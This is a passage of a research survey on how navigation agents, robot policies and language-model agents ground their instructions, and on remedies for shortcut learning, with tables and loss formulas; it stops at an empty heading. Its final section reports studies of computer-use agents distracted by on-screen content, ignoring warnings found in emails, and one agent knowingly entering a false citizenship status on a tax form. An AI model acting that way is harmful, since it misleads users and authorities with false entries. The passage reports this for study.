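The comparison table in *AlphaNav* (Karim, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) lists StreamVLN, a seven-billion-parameter navigator, at 52.8% success on R2R-CE, where the agent moves in small steps. Adding ScaleVLN data raises this to 56.4%. On RxR-CE, the equivalent version of RxR, the same addition raises success from 48.6% to 54.4%.

The best system in the table, Efficient-VLN v2, reaches 73.2% on R2R-CE, while MemVLN reaches 55.0%. Efficient-VLN v2 has eight billion parameters to MemVLN's four billion, and unlike MemVLN it was trained on extra data and practiced correcting its own mistakes, so we can't tell from the table how much the extra data contributed.

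Much smaller datasets can produce similar gains. *VTInstructor* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to draw the upcoming path, the turns and the goal on selected video frames, then trains a model to describe the route without mentioning the drawings. The model trains only on examples that a GPT model scored at least 6 out of 10, based on direction, landmarks, distance and fluency. Adding 20,000 generated instructions to a navigator's human-written training data raised its success rate from 45.1% to 48.4% on R2R-CE and from 41.2% to 44.4% on RxR-CE.

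Yang and colleagues did not test 20,000 instructions from another generator, so the gain may not depend on the quality of their instructions. Some of the gain may also be due to chance. When Karim and colleagues trained AlphaNav three times with different random seeds, its success rate on R2R-CE ranged from 51.8% to 54.5%.

### Higher success without new instructions

AlphaNav, a two-billion-parameter navigator, first learns by imitating reference routes, so it gets little practice in recovering from its own errors. In a second stage, called on-policy correction, the policy controls the agent much of the time, and a program labels each place it reaches with the direction back to the instructed route. This stage raised success from 43.9% to 49.3% without adding buildings or instructions, and two repeats with other seeds gained 5.8 and 3.5 points. The agent may simply have become better at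 returning to the route, although the extra practice could also have helped it match instructions to unfamiliar views.

A second comparison uses the same trained weights in both conditions, so a change in language understanding can't explain the result. AlphaNav succeeded 39.7% of the time when it steered toward a point in its current camera view, and 53.6% when it steered toward a compass-like bearing, which also covers directions behind it. That 13.9-point difference is larger than any gain from generated data in the StreamVLN and VTInstructor comparisons.

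### Does instruction sensitivity rise with scale?

No navigation study appears to have compared the same agent's response to changed instructions before and after training on many more buildings. The three large projects report success and path-following instead. Karim and colleagues did test an agent's response to direction words, but they were evaluating a change to the starting headings used in training. That change raised success while making the agent less sensitive to "left" and "right".

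Yang and colleagues gave one trained navigator instructions from different sources for the same routes. It succeeded 63.3% of the time with VTInstructor's instructions, 61.6% with human ones, and between 21.7% and 48.6% with those from twelve general-purpose models. The navigator was clearly responding to the text, though unfamiliar phrasing may have caused some of the failures.

The closest thing to a before-and-after study concerns robot arms. *π0.5* (2025), which introduced that policy, reports training versions of it on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, each for 40,000 steps and with the same number of different examples. The researchers asked the robot for a particular item and measured how often it picked that item and, separately, how often it put the item in the right place. Both rates rose with the number of locations, so more varied scenes improved the choice of target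 even though the amount of data stayed the same. Some of the improvement could still come from recognizing objects better, because the experiment did not compare different requests in an otherwise identical scene.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) tested a later model on requests that contradicted its training data. The robot had learned to put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a separate bin, and in the test it was asked to do the reverse. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6, but its training data, prompts and architecture had all changed, so the result doesn't show that scale was responsible. In another reversed task, moving food from the microwave to the fridge, π0.7 also needed generated images of the intended result.

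In a separate experiment in the same work, Ai and colleagues removed either the 20% of the data with the most varied tasks or a random 20%, leaving the same amount of data in both cases. Losing the varied tasks hurt performance on new short tasks much more. This supports adding variety instead of volume, but the experiment measured success on new tasks, not how agents respond when the request changes.

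Watts and Cui (2026) found in *Rephrase Before You Act* that changing a single word could still raise or lower the success rate of a version of π0 trained on rephrased instructions by up to 61 percentage points. An agent can be highly sensitive to wording without understanding the request any better.

### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

Comparing a remedy with extra synthetic data requires at least four versions of the same agent: one with the original data, one with the remedy, one with the extra data, and one with both. The AuxRN ablations included all four, and neither the auxiliary losses nor the generated instructions made the other unnecessary. CITL's contrastive losses, however, helped less when the agent also had generated instructions.

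The versions should differ in nothing else, which is harder to arrange than it sounds:

| Hold fixed | How results become hard to interpret otherwise |
|---|---|
| Backbone, including the image encoder | ScaleVLN's rise from 77% to 80% came with a stronger image encoder and altered images |
| Data budget, in examples or in cost | MARVAL's Marky instructions greatly outperformed an older generator's, but there were over five times as many in the same buildings |
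| Training steps | MARVAL's versions trained for anywhere from 630,000 to 5.14 million steps |
| Test episodes and settings | A new stopping threshold and a change in how AlphaNav stores past images added 4.2 points without retraining |

The budget for a remedy should include its labels, simulations and failed examples, and the budget for extra data should include scans, generation and filtering. A study of the instructions alone can use a stricter design that changes only the training instructions, as *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) does to investigate why robots respond poorly to directions about how to perform a task.

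Comparing targeted remedies with more synthetic data requires measuring instruction use as well as success in new buildings. One test is to swap "left" and "right" in the instructions, as *Which way is 'right'?* (2023) did with trained navigators. *Navigating the Nuances* (2024) scored turns, landmarks, rooms, changes of floor and numbers separately, and found strong biases in how models handled directions. Separate scores would show whether extra data had improved landmark recognition but not the handling of turns.

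Each version also needs several training runs. R2R-CE's main test has 1,839 episodes but only 11 buildings, and AlphaNav's average of 53.3% has a 95% interval of 47.1% to 58.8% after accounting for differences between buildings. Comparing versions episode by episode reduces this uncertainty.

### When each choice is better supported

For a navigation agent that has trained in few buildings and has to work in new ones, adding more environments and generated instructions is better supported than targeted remedies. The developer should add buildings before adding more routes in the existing ones, check that the routes are walkable, and then improve the instructions. This evidence covers only navigation success, so a developer who needs the agent to obey unusual requests still has to test that separately.

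The case for a targeted remedy is stronger when diagnosis has found a shortcut that more synthetic data would preserve. In the robot study by Chen and colleagues, extra layouts produced a large gain without more demonstrations, and Cartender's alternative instructions produced a large gain without more training. Both remedies changed which combinations of scene, instruction and action the agent saw. A developer who can generate data at large scale can build the same contrasts into it by requesting different routes from one starting point or placing the requested object in different positions.

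If the agent already chooses the right target or route but drifts off course, on-policy correction is a better first step than targeted remedies or more synthetic data. Stopping errors are harder to diagnose, because an agent can stop in the wrong place after misjudging the distance or misunderstanding the last part of its instruction. Giving AlphaNav a perfect stopping signal raised its success rate from 53.6% to 72.5%, but that gain doesn't show which of the two caused the errors.

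## Checking whether a remedy has moved the agent to another shortcut

A remedy can cause shortcut substitution, in which the agent stops using one shortcut but comes to rely on another, and so still ignores part of its input. Suppose a robot always fetched the soup in a familiar kitchen, whatever anyone asked for. After retraining, it goes right when someone asks for the butter, because the butter was on the right in training. It passes any task-change test that leaves the butter in its usual place, but fails when someone moves it.

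### Three tests before and after the remedy

To check whether the agent has replaced one shortcut with another, the tester runs ordinary, position-swap and task-change tests before and after the remedy, from the same starting states. A drop on the ordinary test means the remedy has damaged the agent's existing skills. Task changes expose a scene shortcut, and position swaps expose a memorized place. As in the original diagnosis, the task-change scenes should keep the possible destinations apart.

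The tester again records where the gripper first closes and looks for a change:

| Change in where the gripper first closes | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Less often at the scene's original target, more often at the requested object | Better grounding |
| Less often at the scene's original target, more often at the requested object's old place | The agent now follows an instruction shortcut |
| Less often at the requested object's old place, more often at the scene's original target | The agent now follows a scene shortcut |
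| Less often at both, more often elsewhere | The remedy has broken a habit without teaching the right action |

Checking a remedy that involves training requires several training runs. Task scrubbing, for example, left one of three π0.5 runs with a shortcut rate of about 90%, and a developer who trained only once could have missed that run or taken it for the typical result. If the remedy doesn't change the weights, it's enough to repeat the tests with different random noise.

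The remedy passes if the reach rate rises on the test for the diagnosed shortcut and does not fall on the other test, while ordinary success holds steady. The changes should be larger than the variation between runs. The tester should also compare results task by task, since a large gain on one object can hide a loss on another.

### Telling a new shortcut from an old one

An agent that shows a different shortcut after a remedy may have had it all along. Suppose that in 100 task-change episodes, the untreated agent goes to the scene's original target 60 times, to the requested object's old place 30 times and to the requested object 10 times. After a remedy, the counts are 10, 70 and 20. Visits to the old place more than doubled, but they made up a similar share of the episodes in which the agent didn't go to the original target: 75% before the remedy (30 of 40) and 78% afterward (70 of 90).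 The remedy has probably uncovered a shortcut that the agent already had rather than taught it a new one.

If the later counts were 10, 85 and 5, the share would have risen to 94%, and the remedy would have strengthened the memorized response. This comparison assumes that the episodes the scene once controlled would otherwise have split in the same proportions as the rest. A more direct check is to test the untreated agent in a scene that contains familiar objects but has no associated task. If the agent already goes to memorized places, the instruction shortcut existed before the remedy.

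If the agent already used the shortcut before the remedy, the developer needs to add a second remedy alongside the first, whereas a shortcut that the remedy introduced is a reason to change the remedy itself. The ECT policies of Chen and colleagues still picked up the usual bowl when the instruction named another object. The ordinary policy did the same, so ECT had left an old shortcut in place.

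Image classifiers have the same problem. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) found that when images contain several misleading cues, methods that reduce reliance on one can increase reliance on another.

### Four remedies on the same benchmark

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang and colleagues compared four remedies with the released π0.5 on three LIBERO suites: Object, Goal and Spatial. Each suite had 500 episodes per test. The table gives averages in percent:

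| Policy | Ordinary success | Position swap: reach | Position swap: success | Task change: reach | Task change: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.7 | 62.6 | 31.7 | 44.6 | 29.6 |
| APT | 96.1 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 50.1 | 30.9 |
| RSS | 96.6 | 78.7 | 46.1 | 58.8 | 37.1 |
| π0.5 with CAG | 87.7 | 61.1 | 29.6 | 47.7 | 32.1 |
| π0.5 with Pathway-Separated Guidance | 95.2 | 76.5 | 44.7 | 50.4 | 34.3 |

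Ordinary success also covers the Long suite, and the figures for APT and RSS on that test come from their own developers. Each row represents one trained policy tested with one noise seed, so the table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

*APT* first trains a robot policy's action network to predict actions from images alone, then trains the policy with instructions as well. This is meant to teach the action network how to move before it trains on data in which the task can be inferred from the scene. APT seems to have exchanged one shortcut for another. Compared with π0.5, it reached the requested object more often when the request changed but less often when the object moved.

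However, APT uses a different vision-language model from π0.5 (Qwen3-VL-2B instead of PaliGemma) and a different action network, so it might have done worse on position swaps even without its first training stage.

*APT* isolates that stage by comparing results with and without training the vision-language model along with the rest. On a pick-and-place benchmark with varied layouts, this training raised success from 88% to 98% on familiar objects and from 56% to 84% on new ones. Going to a memorized place would rarely succeed in varied layouts, so the gains are evidence against substitution. Zhang and colleagues tested a version with the vision-language model frozen. In APT's own LIBERO tests, training that model too raised average success in these three suites from 25% to 32% on position swaps and from 23% to 33% on task changes.

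*APT* also reports a sharper trade-off for LangForce. Averaged over the three suites, LangForce succeeded on 23% of task changes, compared with less than 1% for π0.5, but on only 8% of position swaps, compared with 25%. *APT* suggests that LangForce had come to rely too heavily on language and too little on the layout. But LangForce also has a different base model from π0.5, so this is not a before-and-after comparison either. The baseline score also varies between studies. π0.5 succeeded on almost no task changes in these tests but on 29.6% in those of Zhang and colleagues, so a developer should rerun the untreated policy instead of relying on its published score.

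RSS raised both reach rates by more than 14 points, which is strong evidence that it did not simply replace one shortcut with another. RSS starts from π0.5, but Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned their own version, so the gain could come from the paraphrases, the steering or some other difference in fine-tuning. In Goal's position swaps, however, the reach rate fell from 75.8% to 66.8%.

RSS had also made π0.5 better at doing the usual task when the instruction was empty, but in this test the model reached a newly requested object more often. A model can improve at both, so testing with an empty instruction cannot replace the task-change test.

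Only CAG and Pathway-Separated Guidance used the released π0.5 weights unchanged. CAG raised reach by 3 points on task changes but lowered it slightly on position swaps, and it lowered ordinary success by 9 points. The split between objects described earlier doesn't show in these averages. After position swaps, reaches for the orange juice rose from 14 to 47 out of 50, while reaches for the alphabet soup fell sharply.

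CAG involves no training, so it must have amplified a tendency π0.5 already had to look for the soup in its old place. CAG's original tests, in *When Vision Overrides Language*, changed the request without moving the requested object, so they were poorly suited to revealing this failure.

### Separating the useful effect from the memorized one

Pathway-Separated Guidance avoids CAG's problem by adjusting two effects of the instruction separately. π0.5 starts each set of movements from random noise and refines it in ten steps. At every step, the network predicts a velocity v, which is the direction and size of the next refinement. Zhang and colleagues repeat the prediction with parts of the attention blocked and take the differences:

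v_g = v − v(main-camera tokens cannot attend to object names)

v_d = v − v(action tokens cannot attend to the instruction)

v_new = v + 5v_g − v_d

Here v_g is the part of the prediction that depends on finding the named object in the image, and v_d is the part that comes directly from the instruction. The gripper's opening and closing stay as π0.5 predicted them.

In the earlier moved-butter example, the arm went 1 cm left overall, with a 1 cm pull toward the butter and a 4 cm pull toward its old place. If the effects add, the arm now moves 1 + 5 × 1 + 4 = 10 cm left, toward the butter, whereas CAG sent it right.

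The largest gains came on Object's position swaps, where the reach rate rose from 22.0% to 52.6% and success from 16.6% to 40.8%. When Zhang and colleagues paired the episodes by task and starting state, guidance added 153 reaches and lost none. With a second noise seed, it added 147 and lost 3. They chose the weights of 5 and 1 partly on some of these tasks, but the reach rate also rose, from 18.2% to 42.5%, on episodes that shared no task or starting state with those used to choose the weights.

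They also checked whether the gain came from grounding. Subtracting v_g instead of amplifying it cut reaches on three tasks from 18 to 2 out of 60. On π0, which barely locates moved objects in the image, the method produced only 6 reaches in 500 episodes. Both results suggest that the method relies on grounding the policy already has.

Results for some requests still got worse. When the agent was asked for the butter in a scene that normally had another task, reaches for it fell from 10 out of 50 to none. Reaches for the bowl next to the ramekin fell from 23 to 13, although CAG had raised them to 49. The method also takes about 0.25 seconds per prediction, compared with about 0.16 for π0.5 alone.

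### Three perturbations and two failures

PerturBot provides the clearest evidence of several shortcuts existing side by side. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 to put a named object into a named container, using three changes to the training data:

- **Distractors:** they insert a plausible object into the wrist camera's image, away from the path of the grasp, so that the recorded action stays correct.
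- **Detailed captions:** a vision-language model describes each step with the details that matter for the action. "Pick up the mug" might become an instruction for the left hand to grasp the upright blue mug to the left of the tray.
- **Extra segments:** they add pieces of random movements and failed attempts, with instructions that describe what the robot actually does in each piece.

They measured two failures on a real robot, with 50 trials each. In salience capture, an object close to the wrist camera diverts the arm from the requested one. In motor inertia, the gripper closes on nothing and the arm lifts anyway, because in successful demonstrations a lift always follows a grasp. They measured success separately, on 50 new layouts. The table gives percentages:

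| Training data | Success | Salience capture | Motor inertia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 42 | 68 | 82 |
| With distractors | 52 | 36 | 80 |
| With detailed captions | 54 | 62 | 78 |
| With extra segments | 56 | 64 | 44 |
| Distractors and captions | 64 | 30 | 76 |
| Distractors and segments | 66 | 34 | 40 |
| Captions and segments | 68 | 58 | 38 |
| All three | 84 | 20 | 24 |
| Twice as many ordinary demonstrations | 48 | 66 | 80 |

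Distractors alone nearly halved salience capture and left motor inertia almost unchanged. Motor inertia was already at 82% before any remedy, but a developer who tested only afterward might conclude that the policy had moved from following salient objects to repeating a memorized sequence. In every combination, adding another change lowered both failure rates or left them nearly unchanged, and none raised either. This is evidence that the policy had separate shortcuts that need separate remedies, rather than that it replaced one shortcut with another.

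Each failure rate has a margin of error of roughly 10 points or more, so the small differences in the table are uncertain. The layouts rarely repeat, so the success rate does test whether the policy can find objects in new places. But Liu and colleagues did not run matched position-swap and task-change tests on the robot, and the two failures do not correspond exactly to the instruction and scene shortcuts.

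They did check for a different kind of false improvement, in which a policy takes the shortcut less often only because it has become worse at the task. Removing the wrist camera cut salience capture to 12%, lower than PerturBot achieved, because the policy could no longer see the nearby object up close. But it also cut overall success to 26%. In tests that changed which object was the target, this policy selected the requested object only 48% of the time, compared with 88% for the ordinary policy and 90% for PerturBot. PerturBot also lifted after 24% of empty grasps but 92% of successful ones, so it had not merely learned to lift less often.

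Liu and colleagues turned this pairing into a score that needs no robot trials. Let R be how much the action changes when it should stay the same, as when someone rephrases the request. Let S be the share of the required change that the policy makes when the correct action does change. Both run from 0 to 1, and the score is

2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

A policy that ignores its instruction has R = 0 and S = 0, so it scores 0 despite being perfectly stable. One with R = 0.2 and S = 0.5 scores about 0.62. Across 36 trained policies, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding the targeted failures, compared with 0.31 for ordinary success. The score could therefore help a developer choose which training runs to put through the full acceptance test, but calculating it requires recordings of the correct action before and after each change.

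### When noisy images improve navigation

Better navigation after a change to an agent's visual input is weak evidence that the agent grounds its instruction better. In *Seeing is Believing?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) added deliberately poor images to DUET, a navigation agent with two branches. One branch chooses among nearby places, and the other can send the agent back to places it saw earlier. They gave the agent extra branches, some of which received ordinary images, some an even blend of the correct view and an unrelated one, and some random numbers.

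They tested the agents in new buildings on REVERIE:

| Extra branches | SPL |
|---|---|
| None | 35.75% |
| With random noise | 36.92% |
| Two, with ordinary images | 37.66% |
| One, with ordinary images | 37.9% or 38.09%, depending on the branch |
| Two, with blended images | 39.80% |

Noise apparently helped, but adding branches with ordinary images helped more, so at least part of the gain came from the larger network. The blended images added about 2 points over two ordinary branches. They may have discouraged the agent from memorizing details of its training buildings, as environmental dropout was meant to do. A larger network and less memorization could both improve results without the agent making more use of its instruction.

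The size of the improvement also depends on which measure is reported. The blended images raised SPL by 4 points but success only from 51.55% to 52.29%, so the gain came mainly from shorter routes. On R2R, success rose from 71.99% to 72.71%, and SPL did not change.

Another test replaced the images in DUET's local branch with random noise. Success fell only from 51.55% to 48.65%, whereas removing the branch reduced it to 43.88%. The branch still received the instruction, the positions of nearby places and the features of visible objects, so the small drop does not mean that the agent could navigate without seeing.

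In *A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) examined methods that train visual question-answering models to look at the image regions people consider relevant. Training with irrelevant or random regions produced similar gains. They concluded that the methods worked by keeping the model from overfitting to patterns in the questions, not by improving visual grounding. Substituting irrelevant or random regions is the same kind of control as shuffling FCA-R2R's labels or filling GOAT's dictionaries with random vectors.

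These results show how a remedy can pass the ordinary test for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. The noise study did not measure how the agents responded to changed instructions, so the results are not evidence that the agents switched to another shortcut.

### A navigator that relies less on "left" and "right"

Karim and colleagues changed the training of an early version of AlphaNav so that the agent started out facing random directions. When it needed to turn at least 45 degrees to face the route, they added a clause such as "Turn around." to the start of the instruction. After these changes, success in new buildings rose from 39.4% to 43.0%.

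They then took 389 test episodes whose instructions had "left" or "right" in the first clause, swapped those words and kept the scene the same. The agent's first turn changed direction in 44% of episodes before the new training and in 21% afterward. The swap lowered success by 8.5 percentage points before the new training and by 4.1 afterward.

A perfect agent would not necessarily have a flip rate of 100%. In more than half of the benchmark's test episodes, the route begins more than 90 degrees away from the direction the agent faces, so the agent may have to turn around before "left" describes its next move. In other episodes, the building allows only one turn. A lower flip rate could therefore partly reflect better decisions.

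The new training data may explain the change. If an added clause tells the agent to turn around, that clause determines the first turn, and the "left" that follows it describes a later one. The agent could reasonably learn to give "left" less weight at the start. But it may also have learned to choose the first turn from how the building looks, which would be a move toward a scene shortcut.

This result comes closest in this section to true substitution, because the two agents share a base model and training recipe apart from the change under test. The evidence is still thin, because each figure comes from a single training run and Karim and colleagues did not establish what the agent used in place of the direction words. A follow-up could use only junctions where both turns are open and the agent already faces the route. If the new agent still ignored the swapped word there, the tester could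 change the landmarks in the instruction. An agent that follows the changed landmarks has switched to another part of its instruction, while one that ignores them too is probably choosing its turn from the scene.

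## Applying the remedies to language-model agents and instruction tuning

A language-model agent carries out requests by operating a browser, a phone or other software. The page or screen takes the place of the robot's scene, as a document or the earlier conversation does for a chatbot. The model may do what that context usually calls for instead of what the user asked. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop programs for blind users, describes a user who asked for a 3D pie chart. The agent chose the first, ordinary pie chart in the menu, although the menu also offered a 3D one. In another run, the agent followed a familiar procedure although the interface contradicted it, much like a robot reaching for where an object used to be.

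### Where the analogy breaks

For a language model, the instruction and much of the context are text. Pretraining has already exposed the model to many questions followed by answers, whereas a robot's action network has to learn from demonstrations how words relate to movements. In *BAGEL*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2024) argue that connecting an instruction to a text-based page is relatively easy. The agent lacks experience of how the particular site behaves, such as whether a date field accepts typing or requires a calendar menu.

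The context can also contain text that should change the action. An email may include a warning that the agent should heed, while a coupon on the same screen is irrelevant. Making the agent less sensitive to its context would help it ignore the coupon but would not help it heed the warning.

### Instruction tuning with the instructions removed

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained language model on pairs of instructions and responses. Kung and Peng (2023) tested how much of the benefit remains when the instructions' content is removed, as Lian and colleagues did with robots. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, they trained a model with 770 million parameters on hundreds of language tasks and tested it on 119 others. Each instruction had a task definition and worked examples. They simplified the definition to a list of allowed labels, or removed it if the task had no labels.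 Models trained and tested with these simplified definitions did almost as well as models with full definitions.

Much of the gain came from learning the answer format. On classification tasks, the untuned model gave the right answer 12.8% of the time. Training on one example per task raised this to 43%, and the share of answers in the right format rose from 27% to 97%. But guessing at random among the allowed labels scored 42.6%. With 200 examples per task, the tuned model reached 52%, so it had learned more than the format.

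The simplified instructions still included two worked examples, which can reveal the task, so the experiment shows that the definitions were largely redundant but not that the models ignored their instructions. A separate test of Alpaca, a model tuned on more varied instructions, is more informative because Kung and Peng changed only the test instructions. Simplifying the definitions lowered Alpaca's classification accuracy from 45.1% to 41.7%. On free-text tasks, its score for overlap with the reference answers fell from 44.4 to 34.8. These drops show that Alpaca was using the definitions, mostly where the answer was open-ended.

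Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, removed the instructions from training altogether. Their response tuning uses 1,030 good responses, each preceded by an empty instruction, and minimizes the average of

−log p(response | empty instruction)

At test time, the response-tuned model receives real instructions. A judge model compared its answers with those of the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning, so equal quality would give a win rate of 50%. Response tuning raised the win rate from 2.4% to 43.3% for Llama-2-7B and from 4.7% to 43.7% for OLMo-7B. OLMo's developers had not intentionally included instruction-tuning data in its pretraining, so hidden instruction-tuning examples are unlikely to explain its improvement.

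Hewitt and colleagues found that pretrained models could already match responses to instructions. Given an instruction, untuned Llama-2 assigned a higher probability to the correct response than to another instruction's response in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. The untuned model apparently failed to answer instructions because it assigned a higher probability to other kinds of text, such as a further question, than to either response. Response tuning made responses in general more probable.

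The instruction gave zero bits of information about the response during tuning, yet the tuned model followed instructions. So zero bits in the tuning data does not prevent a pretrained language model from following instructions, although Lian and colleagues concluded that it does prevent robot policies from doing so. The experiment also does not show that instruction-tuned models ignore what people ask.

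Training on real instruction-response pairs still helps models follow the details of an instruction. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) repeated the experiment with newer models and counted how many of an instruction's requirements each answer met. Llama-3.1-8B met 77% after training on pairs and 69% after training on responses alone. Gemma-2-9B met 79% and 74%, respectively. In one example, the instruction asked for keywords after each question, and the response-tuned model put them before it. The agent that chose the wrong pie chart made a similar mistake, following the general request but missing a detail.

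Training can also make a model give the same kind of output whatever the request. When Hewitt and colleagues tuned Llama-2 only on poems, it still gave ordinary answers to other requests and won 22.9% of comparisons. When they tuned it on 1,000 chess games, it answered almost every request with chess moves and won 2.1%. They suspect this is partly because nearly all chess games begin with one of a few moves.

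### Contrastive instruction tuning

*Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added a contrastive loss to the usual training on answers. The loss pulls together the model's vectors for an instruction and a paraphrase of it when both have the same input and answer. It pushes apart the vectors for negative examples, which keep the instruction but change the input and answer, for example by replacing a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. Negatives from other tasks had brought little improvement, because the model already gave different tasks dissimilar vectors.

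The researchers continued training Alpaca on 52,000 examples with a contrastive loss and tested it on ten datasets with unfamiliar wordings of the instructions. Accuracy was 1.5 points higher on paraphrased instructions and 4.4 points higher on instructions with replaced words than after the same training without the loss. They report an average gain of 2.5 points.

The test measures whether the model gives the same answer when the wording changes, but not whether the answer changes when the request does. The loss does not directly train the model to change its answer either. An encoder that discarded the instruction could satisfy the contrastive loss, because the positives share an input and answer while the negatives have different ones. Only the ordinary loss on answers discourages the encoder from doing so. A negative that trains sensitivity to the instruction would keep the input and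 change the request, for example by asking whether a sentence is grammatical instead of whether it is positive.

### Preference pairs that change one input

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses in which an evaluator has preferred one to the other. For an image m, a question q and a response y, define

r(m, q, y) = β log [π(y | m, q) / π_ref(y | m, q)]

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a copy from before training, and β is a constant. The value of r shows how much training has raised the response's probability. With y⁺ as the preferred response and y⁻ as the rejected one, the loss is

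−log σ(r(m, q, y⁺) − r(m, q, y⁻))

If the preferred response looks better even without the image, the model can lower this loss without using the image. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *mDPO* that the model scored about the same on a test of visual questions when every image was removed from the preference data.

Their remedy adds pairs in which the question and response stay the same and only the image changes:

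−log σ(r(m, q, y⁺) − r(m′, q, y⁺))

Here m′ is a cropped version of m that lacks some of the information. If training raises the response's probability by the same factor for both images, the difference is 0 and the loss stays at log 2, or about 0.69. The model can lower the loss only by making the response depend more on the image.

Bunny, a model with three billion parameters, scored 2.28 out of 6 with DPO and 2.96 with the full method, and the share of its answers with invented content fell from 56% to 42%. The image pairs account for most of the gain, since the score without them was 2.36. Using unrelated images instead of crops gave 2.81, which again suggests that near-copies make better negatives. More preference data improved the full method but not ordinary DPO, just as more demonstrations of the same kind did not improve the robots.

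For an agent, the corresponding pair would keep the page and the action but change the instruction. With the chart menu as c, a request for a 3D chart as ℓ, a request for an ordinary chart as ℓ′, and a click on the 3D chart as y, the loss would be

−log σ(r(c, ℓ, y) − r(c, ℓ′, y))

Wang and colleagues suggest that the method could help any model that receives several inputs, but their experiments changed only the image. Training on pairs that change only the instruction could strengthen a memorized response to that instruction, so training would also need pairs that change the page.

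### Writing instructions for existing text

Speaker-Follower trained a speaker to describe routes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) do something similar for text in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*. They train a model on 3,200 human-written pairs to predict the instruction from the response. The model then writes an instruction for each of 502,000 passages from the web. A second model, trained on the same pairs to predict the response from the instruction, scores the new pairs from 1 to 5, and they train only on the highest-scoring ones. After two rounds of scoring and training, about 42,000 pairs remained at the strictest threshold.

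The selection was essential, since adding more selected pairs improved instruction following and adding more unselected pairs did not. The resulting 65-billion-parameter model won 83.7% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model. LIMA, which fine-tuned the same base model on 1,000 hand-picked examples, won 62.7%.

Some of this gain may have nothing to do with the instructions, because selecting good pairs also selects good responses, and Hewitt and colleagues showed how much a model can learn from responses alone. A direct control would train on the same selected passages with their instructions removed or shuffled. The method also gives each passage only one instruction, so the model never sees two different requests about the same document.

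### Writing tasks for recorded web sessions

BAGEL begins with random actions on a website. One language model writes an instruction that the actions could have fulfilled, and another tries to carry it out. The two steps repeat until a third model judges that the instruction and the actions match. BAGEL avoids CAST's hardest problem because software can carry out the new instruction and record what appears on the screen next.

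Murty and colleagues put the resulting demonstrations in the agent's prompt instead of training on them. On ten difficult tasks from MiniWoB++, a set of simple web pages, the average score rose from 46.8 to 61.0. On questions that require tools such as databases and calculators, the score was 40.9 without demonstrations, 42.2 with them, and 41.4 when the researchers shuffled the instructions among the demonstrations. These differences are small, but they suggest that examples of valid actions can help even with the wrong instructions. The demonstrations could also introduce a shortcut, because every flight booking in them was for December, while the test covered the months more evenly.

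In *NNetNav*, Murty, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on data of this kind. A model explores a website, and after every four actions a labeler tries to describe the session so far as a sensible task. If it can't, the exploration stops. Otherwise, the session so far becomes a demonstration and the exploration continues. The researchers used about 10,000 demonstrations from 20 websites to train several versions of an eight-billion-parameter agent. The best scores rose from 1.0% to 16.3% on WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, and from 4.4% to 35.2% on live sites.

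A smaller experiment compared this approach with the usual one, in which a model invents tasks after seeing only a site's first page:

| Training data | MiniWoB++ score | WebArena success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 1.0% |
| Tasks invented from the first page | 0.28 | 4.2% |
| NNetNav's tasks, carried out afresh | 0.36 | 6.0% |
| NNetNav's tasks and original sessions | 0.48 | 7.2% |

The data also makes the instruction more necessary. Murty and colleagues sorted the instructions for each site by intent and measured how evenly they were spread. For the WebArena sites, the average corresponds to roughly 3.8 bits of uncertainty about the intent once the site is known, slightly more than the 3.32 bits in LIBERO Goal. But an agent may still be able to infer the request from a page reached late in a task, such as a full shopping cart. And when one session yields both "search for mugs" and "buy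 a mug", the two demonstrations begin with the same actions, so they differ mainly in when to stop.

*OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) derives tasks from single actions. A program clicks through an app and saves the screen before and after each action. GPT-4o describes the change as a small step, such as opening a menu, and invents a larger task that would include it. It then carries out that task from the beginning, and training favors the trajectories that score best for completion and coherence. The agent also learns to predict each step's short instruction before acting, a counterpart to step-level commands for robots.

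A seven-billion-parameter agent trained on 1,000 of these trajectories succeeded on 17.4% of tasks in AndroidWorld, a test in a simulated phone. When trained instead on 1,500 trajectories for tasks invented in advance, it succeeded on 9.8%. Sun and colleagues also found that human-made data had varied instructions but little variety in the actions. An agent trained on such data has little need to tell the instructions apart.

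### Too much influence from the screen, or too little

In later work on computer-use agents, *Caution for the Environment* (2024) showed that harmless but irrelevant content, such as coupons, could distract agents from the user's goal. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) adapted an earlier pop-up test for agents that receive a structured text description of the screen instead of an image.

*SEAM* (2026) reports the opposite failure. Agents carried out the harmful action in 0.9–17.0% of runs when a warning was in the user's instruction, and in 7.4–58.3% when the same warning was in an email on the screen. The gap may partly reflect who gave the warning, but agents also neglected constraints unrelated to safety when these appeared only on the screen. A DeepSeek agent violated them in every run without extended reasoning and in 92.6% of runs with it.

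Agents do not always act on the information they notice. In an example from *Just Do It!?* (2025), an agent built on Claude Opus 4 noted that the user was not a US citizen, then selected "U.S. Citizen" on a tax form because the user had asked it to. Jiang and colleagues found a similar gap between knowledge and action in robots.

A method that only amplifies the instruction, as CAG does for robots, might make agents less distracted by coupons but more likely to neglect warnings. Training data would need to pair the same screen with different requests, and the same request with screens that call for different actions. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) takes a step toward the second goal with two-stage training meant to keep each action faithful to the evidence on the screen. It notes that earlier methods had mostly assessed or prompted for this faithfulness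 instead of training it.

### Which remedies carry over

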